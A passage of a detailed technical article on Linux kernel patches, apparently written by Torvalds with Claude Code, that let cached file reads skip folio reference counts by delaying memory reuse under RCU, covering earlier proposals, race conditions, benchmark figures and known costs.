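Gladyshev reposted the work in February 2026, noting that the response had been "positive, but little". In April, Gorbunov posted a second version that corrected how the kernel set up frozen pages. Version 4 followed on 8 June and fixed what Gladyshev called "dumb mistakes" in version 3, including safety checks that never fired. Morton replied "Nice numbers" and linked to comments from Sashiko, an AI review service.

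On 20 June Gladyshev reported that the AI review had found a possible race, meaning an error that depends on the order in which threads happen to act. In the new scheme, zero no longer means frozen. The thread that gives up the last reference lowers the count to zero and then, in a separate step, marks the page as frozen and frees it. Another thread can act between those two steps:

1. Thread A lowers the count from 1 to 0, and the machine interrupts it before it can freeze the page.
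2. Thread B finds the same page, raises the count to 1, uses the page normally and lowers the count to 0 again. It then freezes and frees the page.
3. Thread C gets the page for a different purpose, and the count reaches 0 once more.
4. Thread A resumes, finds the zero it expects and freezes the page. It then runs the clean-up routine for the page's old purpose, although the page now has a new one.

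Gladyshev added that thread A would have to sleep for a very long time for this to happen.

Wilcox doubted that this could happen. The kernel always removes a page from the file's index before it gives up the last reference, so thread B should find the page gone from the index when it checks. Wilcox was not quite certain, and thought the code might need extra instructions to make sure all cores saw the two changes in that order. Torvalds admitted that he had not gone back to the patches, but argued that only one thread can succeed in freezing a page, and only that thread frees it. In a second message, he added that it makes no difference if the zero is a later one, provided the thread chooses the clean-up routine based on what the page is now, not what it was earlier. He thought the kernel already did this but said it was worth making explicit. Hildenbrand was also confused by the part about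 clean-up.

If Torvalds was right about how the kernel chooses the routine, the race is harmless even if it can occur, but nobody in these exchanges showed that he was right. Gladyshev posted version 5 on 26 June, with several small fixes but the same core idea. Morton linked to more comments from the AI review that day, and on 27 June Mike Rapoport reported that the patches failed a kernel test for handling faulty memory. It is unclear what happened to the series after that. The contention Torvalds measured in October does not answer that question, because the counter would still have moved between cores with Gladyshev's change in place.

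### Delaying the reuse of folios

Hildenbrand's preferred solution in October 2025 was to free folios under RCU. A thread could then read a folio without taking a reference, and the kernel would not reallocate the memory until the read was over. This would remove the dangers of reusing a folio in the middle of a copy, and the kernel could copy data directly to the program, without a buffer.

Torvalds had suggested the same thing in February 2024, a few hours before he posted his sketch. He thought it might be a good idea in general, but he worried mainly about what would happen when memory ran low. Wilcox had already considered the idea and rejected it for that reason. File data and programs' own data take up most of a computer's memory, and having so much of it waiting for reuse seemed too risky.

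The amount of memory waiting would depend on how fast the kernel frees folios and how long the grace period lasts. The grace period is the time RCU waits until all readers that had already started are done. For example, if a machine frees 5 GB of file data per second and a grace period lasts 20 milliseconds, about 100 MB is waiting at any moment. Most servers can tolerate that, but the wait has no fixed upper limit because a single slow reader can prolong it. Paul McKenney, who maintains RCU, said RCU could do nothing about such a reader, though it could shorten the wait in other cases by using more processor time.

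Overstreet proposed tracking the amount of memory waiting to be freed and speeding up RCU when there was too much of it. McKenney replied that RCU tracked the number of waiting blocks but not their sizes, and wanted to try a simple count first. Overstreet objected that a block could range from under 100 bytes to 2 MB, so a count would be a poor measure of the amount of memory.

Chinner was not convinced there was a problem. The kernel already frees some other caches under RCU, including its records of files and directories, and Chinner had never seen the delay cause a memory shortage. That experience is only partly reassuring, because those records usually take up much less memory than the file data. Chinner asked for measurements before anyone built a fix.

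When the idea came up again in October 2025, Torvalds called it "potentially" interesting but did not think Shutsemau's patch was necessarily a reason to pursue it. Neither he nor Hildenbrand posted code for it in that discussion.

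## How the new patches read a file without taking a reference

The October 2026 patches use RCU (read-copy-update) to delay the reuse of folios so that readers don't need to take a reference. Hildenbrand had preferred this approach a year earlier.

### Read-copy-update

RCU suits data that many threads read and few change. Suppose the kernel keeps a record of network settings, which threads find through a pointer (the record's address in memory). To change a setting, a thread copies the record, updates the copy, and then switches the pointer to the copy in one step. From then on, any thread that follows the pointer gets the updated copy.

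Threads that followed the pointer a moment earlier may still be reading the old record, so the kernel can't free it yet. A reference count would show when they had finished, but every reader would have to update it.

With RCU, a reader only marks where its reading starts and ends, by calling `rcu_read_lock()` and `rcu_read_unlock()`. The code between the two calls is called a read-side section. Despite its name, `rcu_read_lock()` locks nothing and never waits. Before freeing the old record, the kernel waits for a grace period, which lasts until every read-side section that was running when it began has finished.

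For example, a thread switches the pointer at 2 milliseconds and a grace period begins. Reader A reads from 0 to 3 milliseconds, reader B from 1 to 6, and reader C from 4 to 9. The grace period can end at 6 milliseconds, while C is still reading, because C followed the pointer after the switch and can only have the new record. In practice it ends a little later, since the kernel takes time to detect that B has finished.

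The kernel detects this without B's help. In the simplest version of RCU, a thread must not sleep (stop and wait for something, such as a disk) inside a read-side section, and the kernel doesn't switch the core to another thread during one. So if a core has switched threads, gone idle or returned to running ordinary program code since the grace period began, it must have finished any read-side section it was in at the start. The grace period ends once every core has done one of these things. In this version, `rcu_read_lock()` can compile to no processor instructions.

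Other kernels, including many for desktop computers, use a version that lets the kernel interrupt a reader and run another thread. In this version, the reader adds one to a counter in its own thread's record. Other cores don't change that counter, so its cache line doesn't move back and forth between cores. If the kernel interrupts a thread in the middle of a section to run another, it puts the interrupted thread on a list, and the grace period can't end until that thread has resumed and finished the section.

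The cores still have to write some shared data to report their progress, but only about once per grace period. At 10 million reads per second, a grace period of 10 milliseconds covers 100,000 reads. With references, those reads would have changed the same counter 200,000 times.

RCU gives the kernel much less information than a reference count, which shows when a particular folio has no users left. The end of a grace period shows only that all earlier readers have finished, whatever they were reading. The kernel may therefore have to delay freeing a folio until a thread finishes reading a list of network devices, even though that thread has never touched the file.

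### How a folio leaves the cache

Before the patches, cached reads used RCU only for the lookup. The XArray, the file's index, consists of small nodes that the kernel frees under RCU, so a thread can search the index inside a read-side section without the nodes disappearing. Folios had no such protection. As soon as a folio's count reached zero, its memory went back to the allocator, which hands out free memory.

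In February 2023, a year before he posted his sketch, Torvalds wondered whether the kernel should "just bite the bullet" and free page-cache pages under RCU too. The kernel would then no longer need its special function for taking speculative references. Wilcox replied that GUP ("get user pages"), the code that takes references to a program's memory, also used that function. To stop using it there, the kernel would have to delay freeing every page that a program had ever mapped, including pages from drivers, which Wilcox thought would be tricky.

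Wilcox still saw a good reason to do it for the page cache. Ben LaHaise had once worked on a system that made very small reads, of dozens to hundreds of bytes, and always found the data in the cache. This may be the customer system that Wilcox described in 2024.

The October 2026 patches are less ambitious than the 2023 idea. According to Linuxiac, they let "certain reads" skip the reference. The rest of the kernel can presumably keep taking references, which avoids the problem with GUP and the need to rewrite a lot of other code. When Torvalds looked for users of `folio_try_get()` in October 2025, he found many more than he had expected.

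With the patches, a folio's memory becomes available again in four steps:

1. The kernel removes the folio from the file's index, so new readers can no longer find it.
2. The remaining holders release their references, and the count reaches zero.
3. The kernel puts the memory in a queue and waits for a grace period.
4. The memory returns to the allocator, which can give it to any program.

The kernel has to remove the folio from the index before the grace period begins. Otherwise, a thread could find the folio after the grace period had begun, and the grace period would not wait for that thread.

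WinFuture's *Arbeit am Linux-Kernel* (2026) mentions a safety valve that takes effect when more than 1,024 pages per CPU are waiting in the queue. That is 4 MiB per CPU with pages of 4,096 bytes, or 32 MiB on Torvalds's laptop, whose eight hardware threads Linux counts as separate CPUs. The article does not explain what the safety valve does. The kernel can't free the pages early, because a thread may still be reading them. It could shorten the grace period by interrupting the other cores so that they report sooner, or it could make the thread that is freeing memory wait. In either case, the queue can probably still grow beyond 1,024 pages.

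The kernel must also identify which memory to delay freeing. The source code in *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)* clears a folio's link to its file when the kernel removes the folio from the index. When the folio's reference count reaches zero, the kernel therefore can't use that link to identify it as former file data. The patches must either recognise such folios another way, perhaps with a flag, or delay freeing more memory than necessary.

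### The new read path

According to press accounts of the commit message, a thread on the new path reads under RCU without changing the reference count and copies the data directly to the program. If part of the program's buffer is not in memory, the thread falls back to the old path. The accounts do not give the order of the checks. In the list below, "inferred" marks steps that follow from how RCU works, the existing read path or Shutsemau's 2025 patch.

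Suppose a program asks for 100 bytes starting at byte 9,950 of a file that is 10,000 bytes long.

1. The thread enters a read-side section.
2. It looks up page 2 in the file's index and finds the folio (inferred). If there is no folio, it leaves the section and takes the old path, which can fetch the data from disk.
3. It checks the flag which shows that the folio holds valid data (inferred). If the flag is not set, it takes the old path and waits for the data there.
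4. It reads the file's size and finds that only 50 bytes remain before the end (inferred).
5. It copies the 50 bytes from the folio to the program's memory. It does so in a mode in which the copy fails if it would otherwise have to wait (inferred).
6. It leaves the read-side section. If the copy succeeded, the read is finished.

Step 3 has to come before step 4. Page 2 holds the last 1,808 bytes of the file, followed by 2,288 zeros that fill the page. If the thread read the size first, another program might then shorten the file to 9,960 bytes before the kernel loaded the page. The kernel would load the page with zeros after byte 9,960, and the thread, still using the old size, would return 40 of those zeros as file data. The existing read path checks the size after the flag for this reason.

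An ordinary reader looks up the folio again after taking its reference, because the memory may have changed owner in between. The new path should not need this second lookup (inferred). If the thread finds the folio in the index during its read-side section, the memory can't change owner before the section ends. The new path also doesn't need to check a deletion counter after the copy.

As OpenNET notes, the design also uses no intermediate buffer. It therefore avoids the 1,024-byte limit of Shutsemau's patch, although it may have another limit. A long copy lengthens the read-side section only slightly. At 10 GB per second, even a 2 MiB folio takes about 0.2 milliseconds to copy.

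Some reads probably take the old path even though the data is in memory (inferred). One example is a read that reaches a folio the kernel has marked to make the thread start fetching the next part of the file. The old path already starts that fetch. Another example is a read of a folio that the kernel has not yet marked as recently used. Setting that mark writes to the folio's record, and the new path is fast only as long as its readers don't write there.

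Neither path matters for programs that open a file with `O_DIRECT`. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*, normal reads and writes go through the cache, but programs can bypass it, for example with `O_DIRECT`.

### When part of the buffer is missing

The kernel copies the data into memory supplied by the program, but some of that memory may not be in RAM. When a program asks for memory, Linux often reserves only a range of addresses and provides each page when the program first uses it. The kernel may also have moved a page to disk to make room. When the kernel tries to write to a missing page, the processor raises a page fault. The kernel then normally finds a free page, restores the old contents if necessary, and continues the copy.

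Finding a page can involve waiting for a disk, a lock or free memory, but a thread must not wait inside a read-side section. If it did, in the simplest version of RCU, the core would switch to another thread, and the kernel would count the switch as the end of the read. The kernel could then reuse the folio's memory before the first thread had finished copying, which would cause the leak that references prevent.

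The other version of RCU keeps track of interrupted readers, so the grace period would wait for the thread. But the machine could then get stuck if memory were almost full and the only pages the kernel could provide were in the queue. The thread would need one of them to finish its copy, but they couldn't leave the queue until the thread had finished. Linux also lets programs handle some of their own page faults through a feature called userfaultfd, so a program that never responded to a fault could hold up grace periods for the whole machine.

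The thread therefore attempts the copy without being allowed to wait. If the whole buffer is in memory, the copy succeeds as usual. If a page is missing, the processor still raises a fault, but the kernel stops the copy and reports how many bytes were not copied. According to Antipov, the read then falls back to the old path, and the failed attempt makes it slower than before the patches. In the old path, the thread takes a reference and leaves the read-side section before it copies. It can then wait as long as necessary, because the reference protects the folio however many grace periods pass.

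This should happen rarely in a program that keeps reading into the same buffer. The first read brings the missing page into memory, and it stays there for later reads unless the kernel moves it out.

A copy can also fail halfway, for instance when the buffer spans two pages and only the first is present. The program's memory then contains the first part of the file data. The old path can either continue from there or copy everything again. Delayed freeing ensures that even this incomplete copy comes from the folio the thread looked up, which Torvalds's 2025 experiment with direct copying could not guarantee.

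### The same race under three schemes

The schemes differ most clearly when the kernel removes a folio during a read. In this example, a small file contains the 16 characters `balance=00001500`. Core A is reading them when core B empties the file. At the same moment, a password manager on core C requests a page of memory from the kernel to store a password.

The middle column follows the deletion counter from the patch by Shutsemau, which again starts at 40.

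| Event | Existing path, with a reference | 2025 patch, with a deletion counter | October 2026 patches, with delayed freeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A finds the folio | A raises the reference count from 1 to 2 | A notes the value 40; the reference count stays at 1 | A is in a read-side section; the reference count stays at 1 |
| A copies `balance=` | To the program | To a buffer in the kernel | To the program |
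| B empties the file and removes the folio | The reference count falls to 1 | The deletion counter rises to 42, and the reference count falls to 0 | The reference count falls to 0 |
| C asks for a page | C gets a different page | C may get this page and write the password to it | C gets a different page; this one is in the queue |
| A copies the next 8 bytes | `00001500`, to the program | Possibly part of the password, to the buffer | `00001500`, to the program |
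| A finishes | A releases its reference, and the kernel frees the page | A sees 42, discards the copy and takes the ordinary path | A leaves the section, and the kernel frees the page after the grace period |
| The program receives | 16 bytes of old data | Nothing, because the file is now empty | 16 bytes of old data |

The password never reaches the program, but with the deletion counter, core A may read part of it into the kernel's own buffer before discarding it. In an October 2025 remark that Dickins later quoted, Hildenbrand gave device registers as the worst case for such a read, because reading a register's address can make the hardware do something. Shutsemau doubted that ordinary memory was ever converted into such registers. Delayed freeing avoids the problem in this race because the page has no new owner while A is reading it.

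All the results in the last row are acceptable. The read and the emptying of the file overlapped, so the kernel may return the data as it was before or after the change. The deletion counter happens to produce the newer result because any removal forces the thread to start again.

B could also remove the folio after A has found it but before A has taken a reference or copied anything. On the existing path, A's attempt to take a reference fails if the count is already zero, and otherwise its second lookup shows that the folio has gone. Either way, A retries the lookup and finds the file empty. With delayed freeing, A copies the 16 old bytes without detecting the removal. In a few cases, then, the new path can return data that the kernel has just removed, where the existing path would not. If A starts its lookup after the removal, it finds nothing under any of the three schemes.

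The kernel might also interrupt A halfway through the copy and run another thread for 30 milliseconds. Delayed freeing would then hold up the other pages that enter the queue during that time, even those from files A has never opened, whereas a reference would hold up only the page A is copying.

### What delayed freeing guarantees

Delayed freeing guarantees that memory is not reassigned to another user while a thread is reading it. In a 2025 reply to Torvalds, Hildenbrand said he wanted this guarantee. However, the folio may no longer belong to the file, and another program may change its contents during the copy, as it can on the existing path.

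The guarantee holds only if every folio goes through the queue when it leaves the page cache. This includes the old page left behind by migration, which Dickins had raised as a problem for the 2025 patch. A thread still reading that page gets the right data if the page waits for a grace period, but otherwise has the same problem as before. It is not clear whether the patches cover this case, although they would be unsafe if they didn't.

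Memory can also change owner without being freed in between. The `splice()` system call moves data between files and pipes, and in some cases the kernel moves a whole folio from one file's cache to another filesystem instead of copying it. It first checks the reference count to make sure nothing else is using the folio, but that count doesn't include a thread on the new path. Antipov reports that the patches change the behaviour of some mechanisms for transferring data, and this may be why.

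Delayed freeing alone does not resolve Hildenbrand's worry about the kernel splitting a folio during a read. When the kernel splits a large folio into smaller ones, it first sets the reference count to zero to keep other users out, then rewrites the folio's records. The file data stays in place, so the split does not expose data from reused memory. But a thread on the new path doesn't check the count, so it might look up the folio's size or starting point while the kernel is changing them. The path needs some protection against this, such as checking that the records have not changed or calculating the address without them. The accounts of the commit message don't include how Torvalds and Claude Code dealt with this.

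### The eight patches

The top commit on the branch, 4c0f3697118e of 10 October, has a message that describes the whole series, including the measurements and the known problems. WinFuture calls this message a cover letter, the introduction that kernel developers normally send with a patch series. The news reports rely on it and do not describe the eight patches individually, so the main parts of the work can be listed but not matched to specific patches.

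| Part of the work | What it does | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed freeing | Keeps memory that has left the page cache out of use for a grace period | Rudra, Antipov |
| Safety valve | Responds when more than 1,024 pages per CPU are waiting | WinFuture |
| New read path | Copies cached data under RCU without changing the reference count | Linuxiac, OpenNET |
| Fallback | Sends a read to the old path if its buffer is missing from memory | Antipov |
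| Low-memory changes | Deal with a failure that an earlier version showed on a system with 2 GB of memory | Antipov |

Claude Code also wrote test programs, but it is unclear whether they are among the eight patches or Torvalds kept them separately.

Delayed freeing almost certainly comes before the new read path in the series (inferred). Kernel developers expect the kernel to build and run correctly after each patch, because they often look for the cause of a bug by repeatedly halving the history and testing the version in the middle, which may land them on any patch. If the new read path came first, some of the versions in between could leak one program's data to another. The title of the top commit fits this order, since it mentions reading "without folio references", the step in which readers stop taking them.

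A kernel with only the earlier patches would delay freeing memory without making any read faster. It would be of little use in practice, but reviewers could use it to measure the overhead of the delay separately from the speedup.

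## What the speed tests measured

In the main test of the patches, each thread reads 16 bytes from the same file in a loop, as fast as it can. The result is the total number of reads per second across all threads. The file fits in one page and is already in the page cache, so every read uses the same folio and none waits for a disk. On an unpatched kernel, all the threads therefore compete for one reference count.

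Linuxiac reports that Torvalds's laptop has an Intel Core i7-8565U, a 2018 processor for thin laptops. The processor has four cores and eight hardware threads. The file was on ext4, a common Linux filesystem. Some of the kernel's protections against processor flaws such as Spectre, which slow down system calls (requests from a program to the kernel), were off. Each thread had its own core in the test with four threads, while two threads shared each core in the test with eight.

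*Линус Торвальдс тестирует использование искусственного интеллекта для создания изменений в ядре* gives the most precise figures, which are totals for all threads in millions of reads per second. The last column shows the smallest and largest possible gains, calculated from opposite ends of the ranges.

| Threads | Before | With the patches | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.9–8.1 | 8.8–8.9 | 9–13% |
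| 4 | 8.9–11.6 | 25–26 | 2.2–2.9 times |
| 8 | 9.9–10.4 | 30–33 | 2.9–3.3 times |

Only the eight-thread test became three times as fast. The ranges before and after the patches don't overlap in any row, so even the small gain for one thread is probably real, although it is unclear how many times each test ran. The four-thread results varied by 30% before the patches and by 4% with them. Contended tests are often erratic because their speed depends on which core happens to get the cache line next.

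The test moves little data. Eight threads making a total of 31.5 million 16-byte reads per second receive about 500 MB per second, and a single thread copying large blocks can get several times that. The test measures how quickly the kernel can start and finish a read, and the result hardly depends on how fast the kernel copies data.

It is also not certain who started the test runs. Rudra and Linuxiac both write that Torvalds did the measurements himself, but in his commit message he wrote, "The measurements were run on my machine." Claude Code wrote the test programs and can run commands, so it may have started some of the runs.

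### The time each read takes

The totals are easier to interpret as the time one thread needs for one read, which is the number of threads divided by the total reads per second. With the midpoint of each range, this gives:

| Threads | Before | With the patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 125 ns | 113 ns |
| 4 | 390 ns | 157 ns |
| 8 | 788 ns | 254 ns |

Before the patches, eight threads together completed only about 27% more reads than one thread working alone. Each of the eight took 788 nanoseconds per read, more than six times as long as the single thread. The patches cut that time by about 530 nanoseconds, most of which the threads had presumably spent waiting for the counter.

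Reads also became 12 nanoseconds faster with a single thread, which has no other threads to wait for. Two uncontended atomic operations take a little less time than that on this processor, and the rest could be the second lookup in the file's index, which the new path should not need.

In the February 2024 message that Overstreet quoted, Torvalds expected the system call to take orders of magnitude longer than the atomic operations, even if the cache line was moving between cores. He was roughly right for one thread, since the work the patches removed took 12 nanoseconds and everything else took 113, a difference of one order of magnitude. For eight threads he was wrong, because the removed work took about twice as long as everything else. Turning the mitigations on would make system calls take longer, which would bring the results closer to his expectation.

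### Why eight threads are not eight times as fast

With eight threads, the patched kernel completed about 31.5 million reads per second, less than half the roughly 71 million it would have completed if each thread had matched the speed of the single thread. This is mainly because the laptop has only four cores. Two threads on the same core share its arithmetic units and private caches, so the second makes progress mostly while the first is waiting, and it adds much less than a second core would. Four threads completed about 25.5 million reads per second, so going to eight raised the total by 24%, a typical gain from running two threads per core.

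The four-thread result needs a different explanation, because each of those threads had its own core. Together they completed 2.9 times as many reads as one thread, rather than the ideal four. A lower clock speed probably accounts for much of the gap. Intel rates the i7-8565U at up to 4.6 GHz, but the chip normally reaches that speed only when most of its cores are idle, and a thin laptop can't cool four busy cores at full speed for long. A drop from 4.6 GHz with one busy core to 3.3 GHz with four would explain the whole gap.

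Without a record of the clock speeds, the tests cannot show whether the patched threads still delay each other elsewhere in the kernel. Any such delay must be fairly small on this laptop, but it could become the next bottleneck on a machine with 100 cores.

### The 23-fold figure

From 16 October, headlines gave a much higher number. Tom's Hardware reported a 23-fold improvement in a synthetic test, a program written only to measure speed. The French article *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif* also put the figure in its headline, but its summary says the real effect will probably be much smaller and will mainly help servers.

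PCWPlus' *A Linux alkotója is lelkesen fejleszt AI segítségével*, a Hungarian retelling of the Tom's Hardware article, reports that Torvalds measured a 23-fold gain but said the real gain would be much lower, because a synthetic test pushes the system to a maximum it never reaches in practical use. PCWPlus does not quote him or name the machine. Linuxiac and Rudra, who both link to the commit of 10 October, give only the threefold result, so it is unclear which machine, test and version of the patches produced the 23-fold figure.

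It can't come from the eight-thread test on the laptop. An increase from 10 million reads per second to 230 million would require each thread to finish a read every 35 nanoseconds, but a patched read takes 113 nanoseconds even when only one thread is running.

A machine with many more cores could produce such a figure, because contention gets worse as cores are added, while readers that change no shared data can keep speeding up. In the results Gladyshev published for the unpatched kernel in December 2025, one thread on the Intel server completed 1.34 million reads per second and 24 threads completed 2.33 million. If 24 cores could each work as fast as one core alone, they would complete about 32 million, or 14 times the measured total. The same calculation for the AMD server, which has 192 cores, gives a ratio of more than 200. These ratios are upper limits, but 23 is well below the limit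 for a large machine.

Torvalds had such a machine in 2024, when he tried his sketch on 32 cores. If it also reached about 10 million reads per second without the patches, a 23-fold gain would mean 7.2 million per core. That is close to the 7.9 million per core that the laptop reached with eight threads, which suggests the 23-fold figure came from the 32-core machine. But the unpatched speed is a guess, and Torvalds may equally have used a different test or a later version of the patches. The source of the 23-fold figure is still unknown, so the threefold gain is the only one with a known machine and method.

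### Mitigations and real programs

The test threads do nothing between reads, so any other work a thread has to do reduces the benefit of the patches.

Mitigations have this effect because they add time to every system call. Suppose that turning them all on added 200 nanoseconds to each read in the eight-thread test. A patched read would then take about 454 nanoseconds instead of 254, and the total would fall from 31.5 million reads per second to about 17.6 million. The unpatched kernel's total would stay near 10 million, because its threads already spend most of their time waiting for the counter and much of the extra work would replace waiting. The gain from the patch would shrink from about 3.1 times to about 1.7. The mitigations may add more or less than 200 nanoseconds on this laptop.

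Most computers run with mitigations on, so they would gain less than Torvalds's setup did. Some dedicated machines run without mitigations, probably including the one Wilcox described in 2024.

The speedup also depends on how much other work the program does between reads. If each of the eight threads spent 2 microseconds processing the result of each read, together they would make about 3.5 million reads per second. The laptop's counter can handle 10 million, so the threads would seldom wait for it, and the patches would make the program only a few per cent faster. On this laptop, the large gains disappear once each thread does more than about half a microsecond of other work per read.

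That threshold rises with the number of threads. If 64 threads shared a counter with the same limit of 10 million reads per second, each would have to do about 6 microseconds of other work per read to avoid a queue. A database lookup or a response to a web request could easily take less time than that. A busy server is therefore more likely than a laptop to benefit in ordinary use, as long as its threads are reading the same folio.

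Threads in real programs may also share more than the folio. When threads of one process use the same open file, each read also changes a second shared counter, the reference count on the kernel's record of that open file. The test evidently avoided this, for example by letting each thread open the file separately, because otherwise the folio's reference count could hardly have accounted for 99.92% of the load HITM events. In programs that do share an open file between threads, the second counter would still slow the threads down with the patches applied.

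The test also leaves out the work that the patches add. No folio leaves the page cache while the threads are reading, so none has to wait in the queue for a grace period. The threads keep using the same buffers, so they almost never fall back to the old path. A server that constantly reads new files and discards old ones to make room would queue folios and fall back to the old path much more often.

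### Other processors and filesystems

All four cores of the i7-8565U are on one chip. On a server with two processors, where cache lines take longer to move, the unpatched kernel should do worse and the patches should help more. The effect on Arm processors is harder to predict. Many of them can carry out an atomic operation in a shared cache instead of first bringing the line to the core, so contention may slow them down by a different amount.

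The filesystem could matter even more than the processor. On ext4, a cached read goes almost directly to the shared code that the patches change. XFS, which is common on servers, takes a lock on the file first. Many readers can hold this lock at once, but each has to update the lock's count of readers. If XFS still does this for every read, its threads would keep competing for the lock even when they no longer compete for the folio's counter, and much of the gain could be lost. The patches may not affect tmpfs, which keeps files only in memory, because it has its own code for reading.

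The threefold result has some indirect support from Shutsemau's 2025 patch, which also avoided the counter and brought a similar gain of up to 2.8 times. But that patch had a different design, so it supports the diagnosis more than it supports these particular patches.

Nobody appears to have published an independent benchmark of the October branch. Intel's kernel test robot automatically builds and tests code from many developers' repositories, and one of its benchmarks has many tasks read the same file, but it is unclear whether the robot has tested this branch. The branch is public, so anyone with a large server could compile the kernel with and without the eight patches and run the same kind of loop on several filesystems with mitigations enabled.

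## Costs, known problems and whether the patches were merged

The patches reduce the overhead of reading cached data by making the kernel wait longer before reusing memory. Programs that do many short reads benefit, but the delay affects every program that uses the page cache. Torvalds listed the resulting problems in the commit message and, according to Antipov, invited other developers to look into the debatable choices.

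### How much memory waits

Rudra says that with the patches, more memory "sits idle for a moment". The amount of idle memory added is the rate at which pages leave the cache multiplied by the time each page waits.

That time is usually longer than one grace period. A page that joins the queue halfway through a grace period must wait until the next one ends, because a reader that started since the current one began may still be using the page. If grace periods run back to back and pages arrive evenly, the average wait is one and a half grace periods, or about 30 milliseconds for a grace period of 20 milliseconds. All the rates and delays in this table are assumed.

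| Situation | Memory leaving the cache | Wait | Memory idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop copying photos | 200 MB/s | 30 ms | 6 MB |
| Server with 64 GB, reading files too large to keep in memory | 5 GB/s | 30 ms | 150 MB |
| The same server with one very slow reader | 5 GB/s | 1 s | 5 GB |
| Virtual machine with 2 GB, creating and deleting temporary files | 2 GB/s | 30 ms | 60 MB |
| The same virtual machine, with one virtual processor paused | 2 GB/s | 300 ms | 600 MB |

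The idle memory is negligible on the laptop and tolerable on the server unless something prolongs the grace period. This is a bigger risk for small virtual machines, because their host may pause a virtual processor to run another customer's work. If that processor was in the middle of a read, the grace period can't end until it runs again.

Deleting a large file can briefly make a lot of memory unusable because all the file's cached pages leave the cache at once. If a program on the 2 GB machine deletes a 1 GB file that is entirely in the cache, up to half the machine's memory may be unusable for the next 30 milliseconds. Antipov says programs that constantly create and delete data are the most likely to increase memory use. Software builds and automated test systems do this often. A server that keeps reading the same files would be barely affected, since few of its pages leave the cache.

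### When memory is short

The delay doesn't matter while a machine has plenty of free memory, because a program that needs a page gets a different one. When no other pages are free, the kernel evicts cached file data to meet a program's immediate need, but the evicted pages go into the queue instead of to the program. The kernel may respond by evicting still more, including data that programs will soon have to read from disk again.

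If the kernel can't find enough memory, its last resort is the out-of-memory (OOM) killer, which ends a running process to free its memory. According to Antipov, an early version of the patches triggered the OOM killer too soon in a test on a system with 2 GB of memory. That system was probably a virtual machine, or the laptop with most of its memory disabled, because the patches had not run on any computer other than the laptop.

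The likely cause is an error in how the kernel counts memory. Before it kills a process, the kernel estimates how much memory it could still recover by evicting more of the cache. Pages in the queue have left the cache but are not free yet, so an estimate that counts only cached and free pages misses them. The kernel then kills a process although enough memory would have become available a few milliseconds later.

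Later changes to the patches let the system pass this test but did not fully solve the problem of accounting for queued pages, so a different workload might still trigger the OOM killer too early. A container with a memory limit could also run out while the rest of the machine has memory to spare, if queued pages still count towards that limit.

The safety valve's threshold is 1,024 waiting pages per CPU, so the amount of memory it allows depends on the machine's page size and number of CPUs. With 4 KiB pages, the threshold is 32 MiB on the laptop but 1 GiB on a machine with 256 CPUs. Some Arm servers use 64 KiB pages, which would make it 64 MiB per CPU, or 8 GiB on a machine with 128 CPUs. A threshold based on the machine's total memory would be more consistent.

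The failed test gives some support to Wilcox's 2024 concern about memory shortages, at least for small machines. Nobody knows yet how often such shortages would happen on ordinary servers.

### Finding adjacent pages

Delayed freeing also interferes with some requests for contiguous physical memory. For example, a 2 MiB "huge page", which many databases and virtual machines use, needs 512 adjacent 4 KiB pages. The kernel can't assemble one from a block if any of its pages is still in the queue.

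On phones and embedded devices, some cameras and video decoders need large contiguous buffers, so the kernel reserves memory for them and lets the page cache use it when the hardware is idle. When a user opens the camera, the kernel has to clear that memory quickly. It can move pages that are in use and take pages that are free, but a page in the queue is neither in use nor free, so the request for a buffer may fail or the camera may start slightly late.

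The kernel could wait for a grace period and then try again, which would probably be acceptable for a camera. Antipov mentions no fix.

### Reads into missing memory

The patches make a read slower when part of the program's buffer is missing from memory, because the first copy fails. Antipov reports that in Torvalds's test of this case, a read went from about 4,100 processor cycles to 6,500. The extra 2,400 cycles take roughly 0.6 microseconds.

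Whether this matters depends on how often a read hits a missing page. In the main test with eight threads, a read went from about 2,950 cycles to 725, so one read that hits a missing page cancels the saving from roughly one ordinary read. A single thread saves only about 12 nanoseconds per read, or at most 55 cycles at the laptop's top speed, so it would need more than 40 ordinary reads to make up for one that hits a missing page.

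A program that reads 16 bytes at a time into new memory still benefits overall, because it encounters a missing page only once in 256 reads. A program that reads 4,096 bytes at a time, always into a new page, would incur the extra overhead on every read. Many programs load a whole file into newly allocated memory with one large request. If the thread stays on the old path for the rest of the request, these programs incur the overhead only once, and the effect will not be noticeable.

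The kernel could make sure the first part of the buffer is present before trying the copy, but that would add a little work to every read. It is unclear whether Torvalds considered this.

### The work of freeing pages later

The commit message also leaves open how much processor time the kernel needs to free large numbers of queued pages under sustained load. Normally a core frees a page soon after using it, while the page's record is still in that core's cache. If it frees the page later, it may have to fetch the record from memory again.

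At 5 GB per second, about 1.2 million 4 KiB pages leave the cache every second. If the delay added 100 cycles to freeing each page (again an assumption), it would use about 3.5% of a 3.5 GHz core. A grace period can also release thousands of pages at once, and a core that has to process them all may hold up other work. People who run servers with strict response times would care more about that than about the lost processor time.

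### Compatibility and missing tests

Linuxiac lists compatibility among the unresolved issues. If the changes to data transfer that Antipov mentions affect `splice()`, the simplest safe solution would be to copy the data instead of moving whole folios. That would slow programs that use `splice()` to avoid copying.

The patches also need further analysis on s390, the processor architecture of IBM's mainframes. Antipov does not say why, but these machines can run protected virtual machines whose memory the host's kernel cannot read without first calling the firmware. A copy that isn't allowed to wait might not be able to make that call.

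Torvalds had not built the patches for 32-bit processors. A 32-bit kernel often can't keep all of a machine's memory accessible at once, so it has to map some pages temporarily before reading them. Code that omits this step can work on a 64-bit laptop and fail on a 32-bit device. Some configurations of the 64-bit kernel were also untested.

He also had not run xfstests, the standard filesystem test suite, which includes programs that read files while shortening them or punching holes in them. Most surprisingly, he had not used KASAN, the Kernel Address Sanitizer, which reports accesses to freed kernel memory as they happen. If some pages left the cache without going through the queue, KASAN could catch a thread reading one of them. The speed tests couldn't reveal this mistake because no pages left the cache while they ran.

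Torvalds could have run both tests on his laptop. He published the patches without these tests, which suggests he wanted to show that the idea worked and did not yet consider the code a candidate for mainline.

### What reviewers have said

No memory-management developer is known to have publicly reviewed the series on technical grounds, and no second version is known to exist. One reason may be that Torvalds probably did not email the patches, so reviewers had no message to reply to.

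In a review, Hildenbrand would probably welcome the approach, since he wanted this kind of delay in October 2025, but he would want to know how the new path handles the kernel splitting a folio. Dickins would have reason to ask about migration again.

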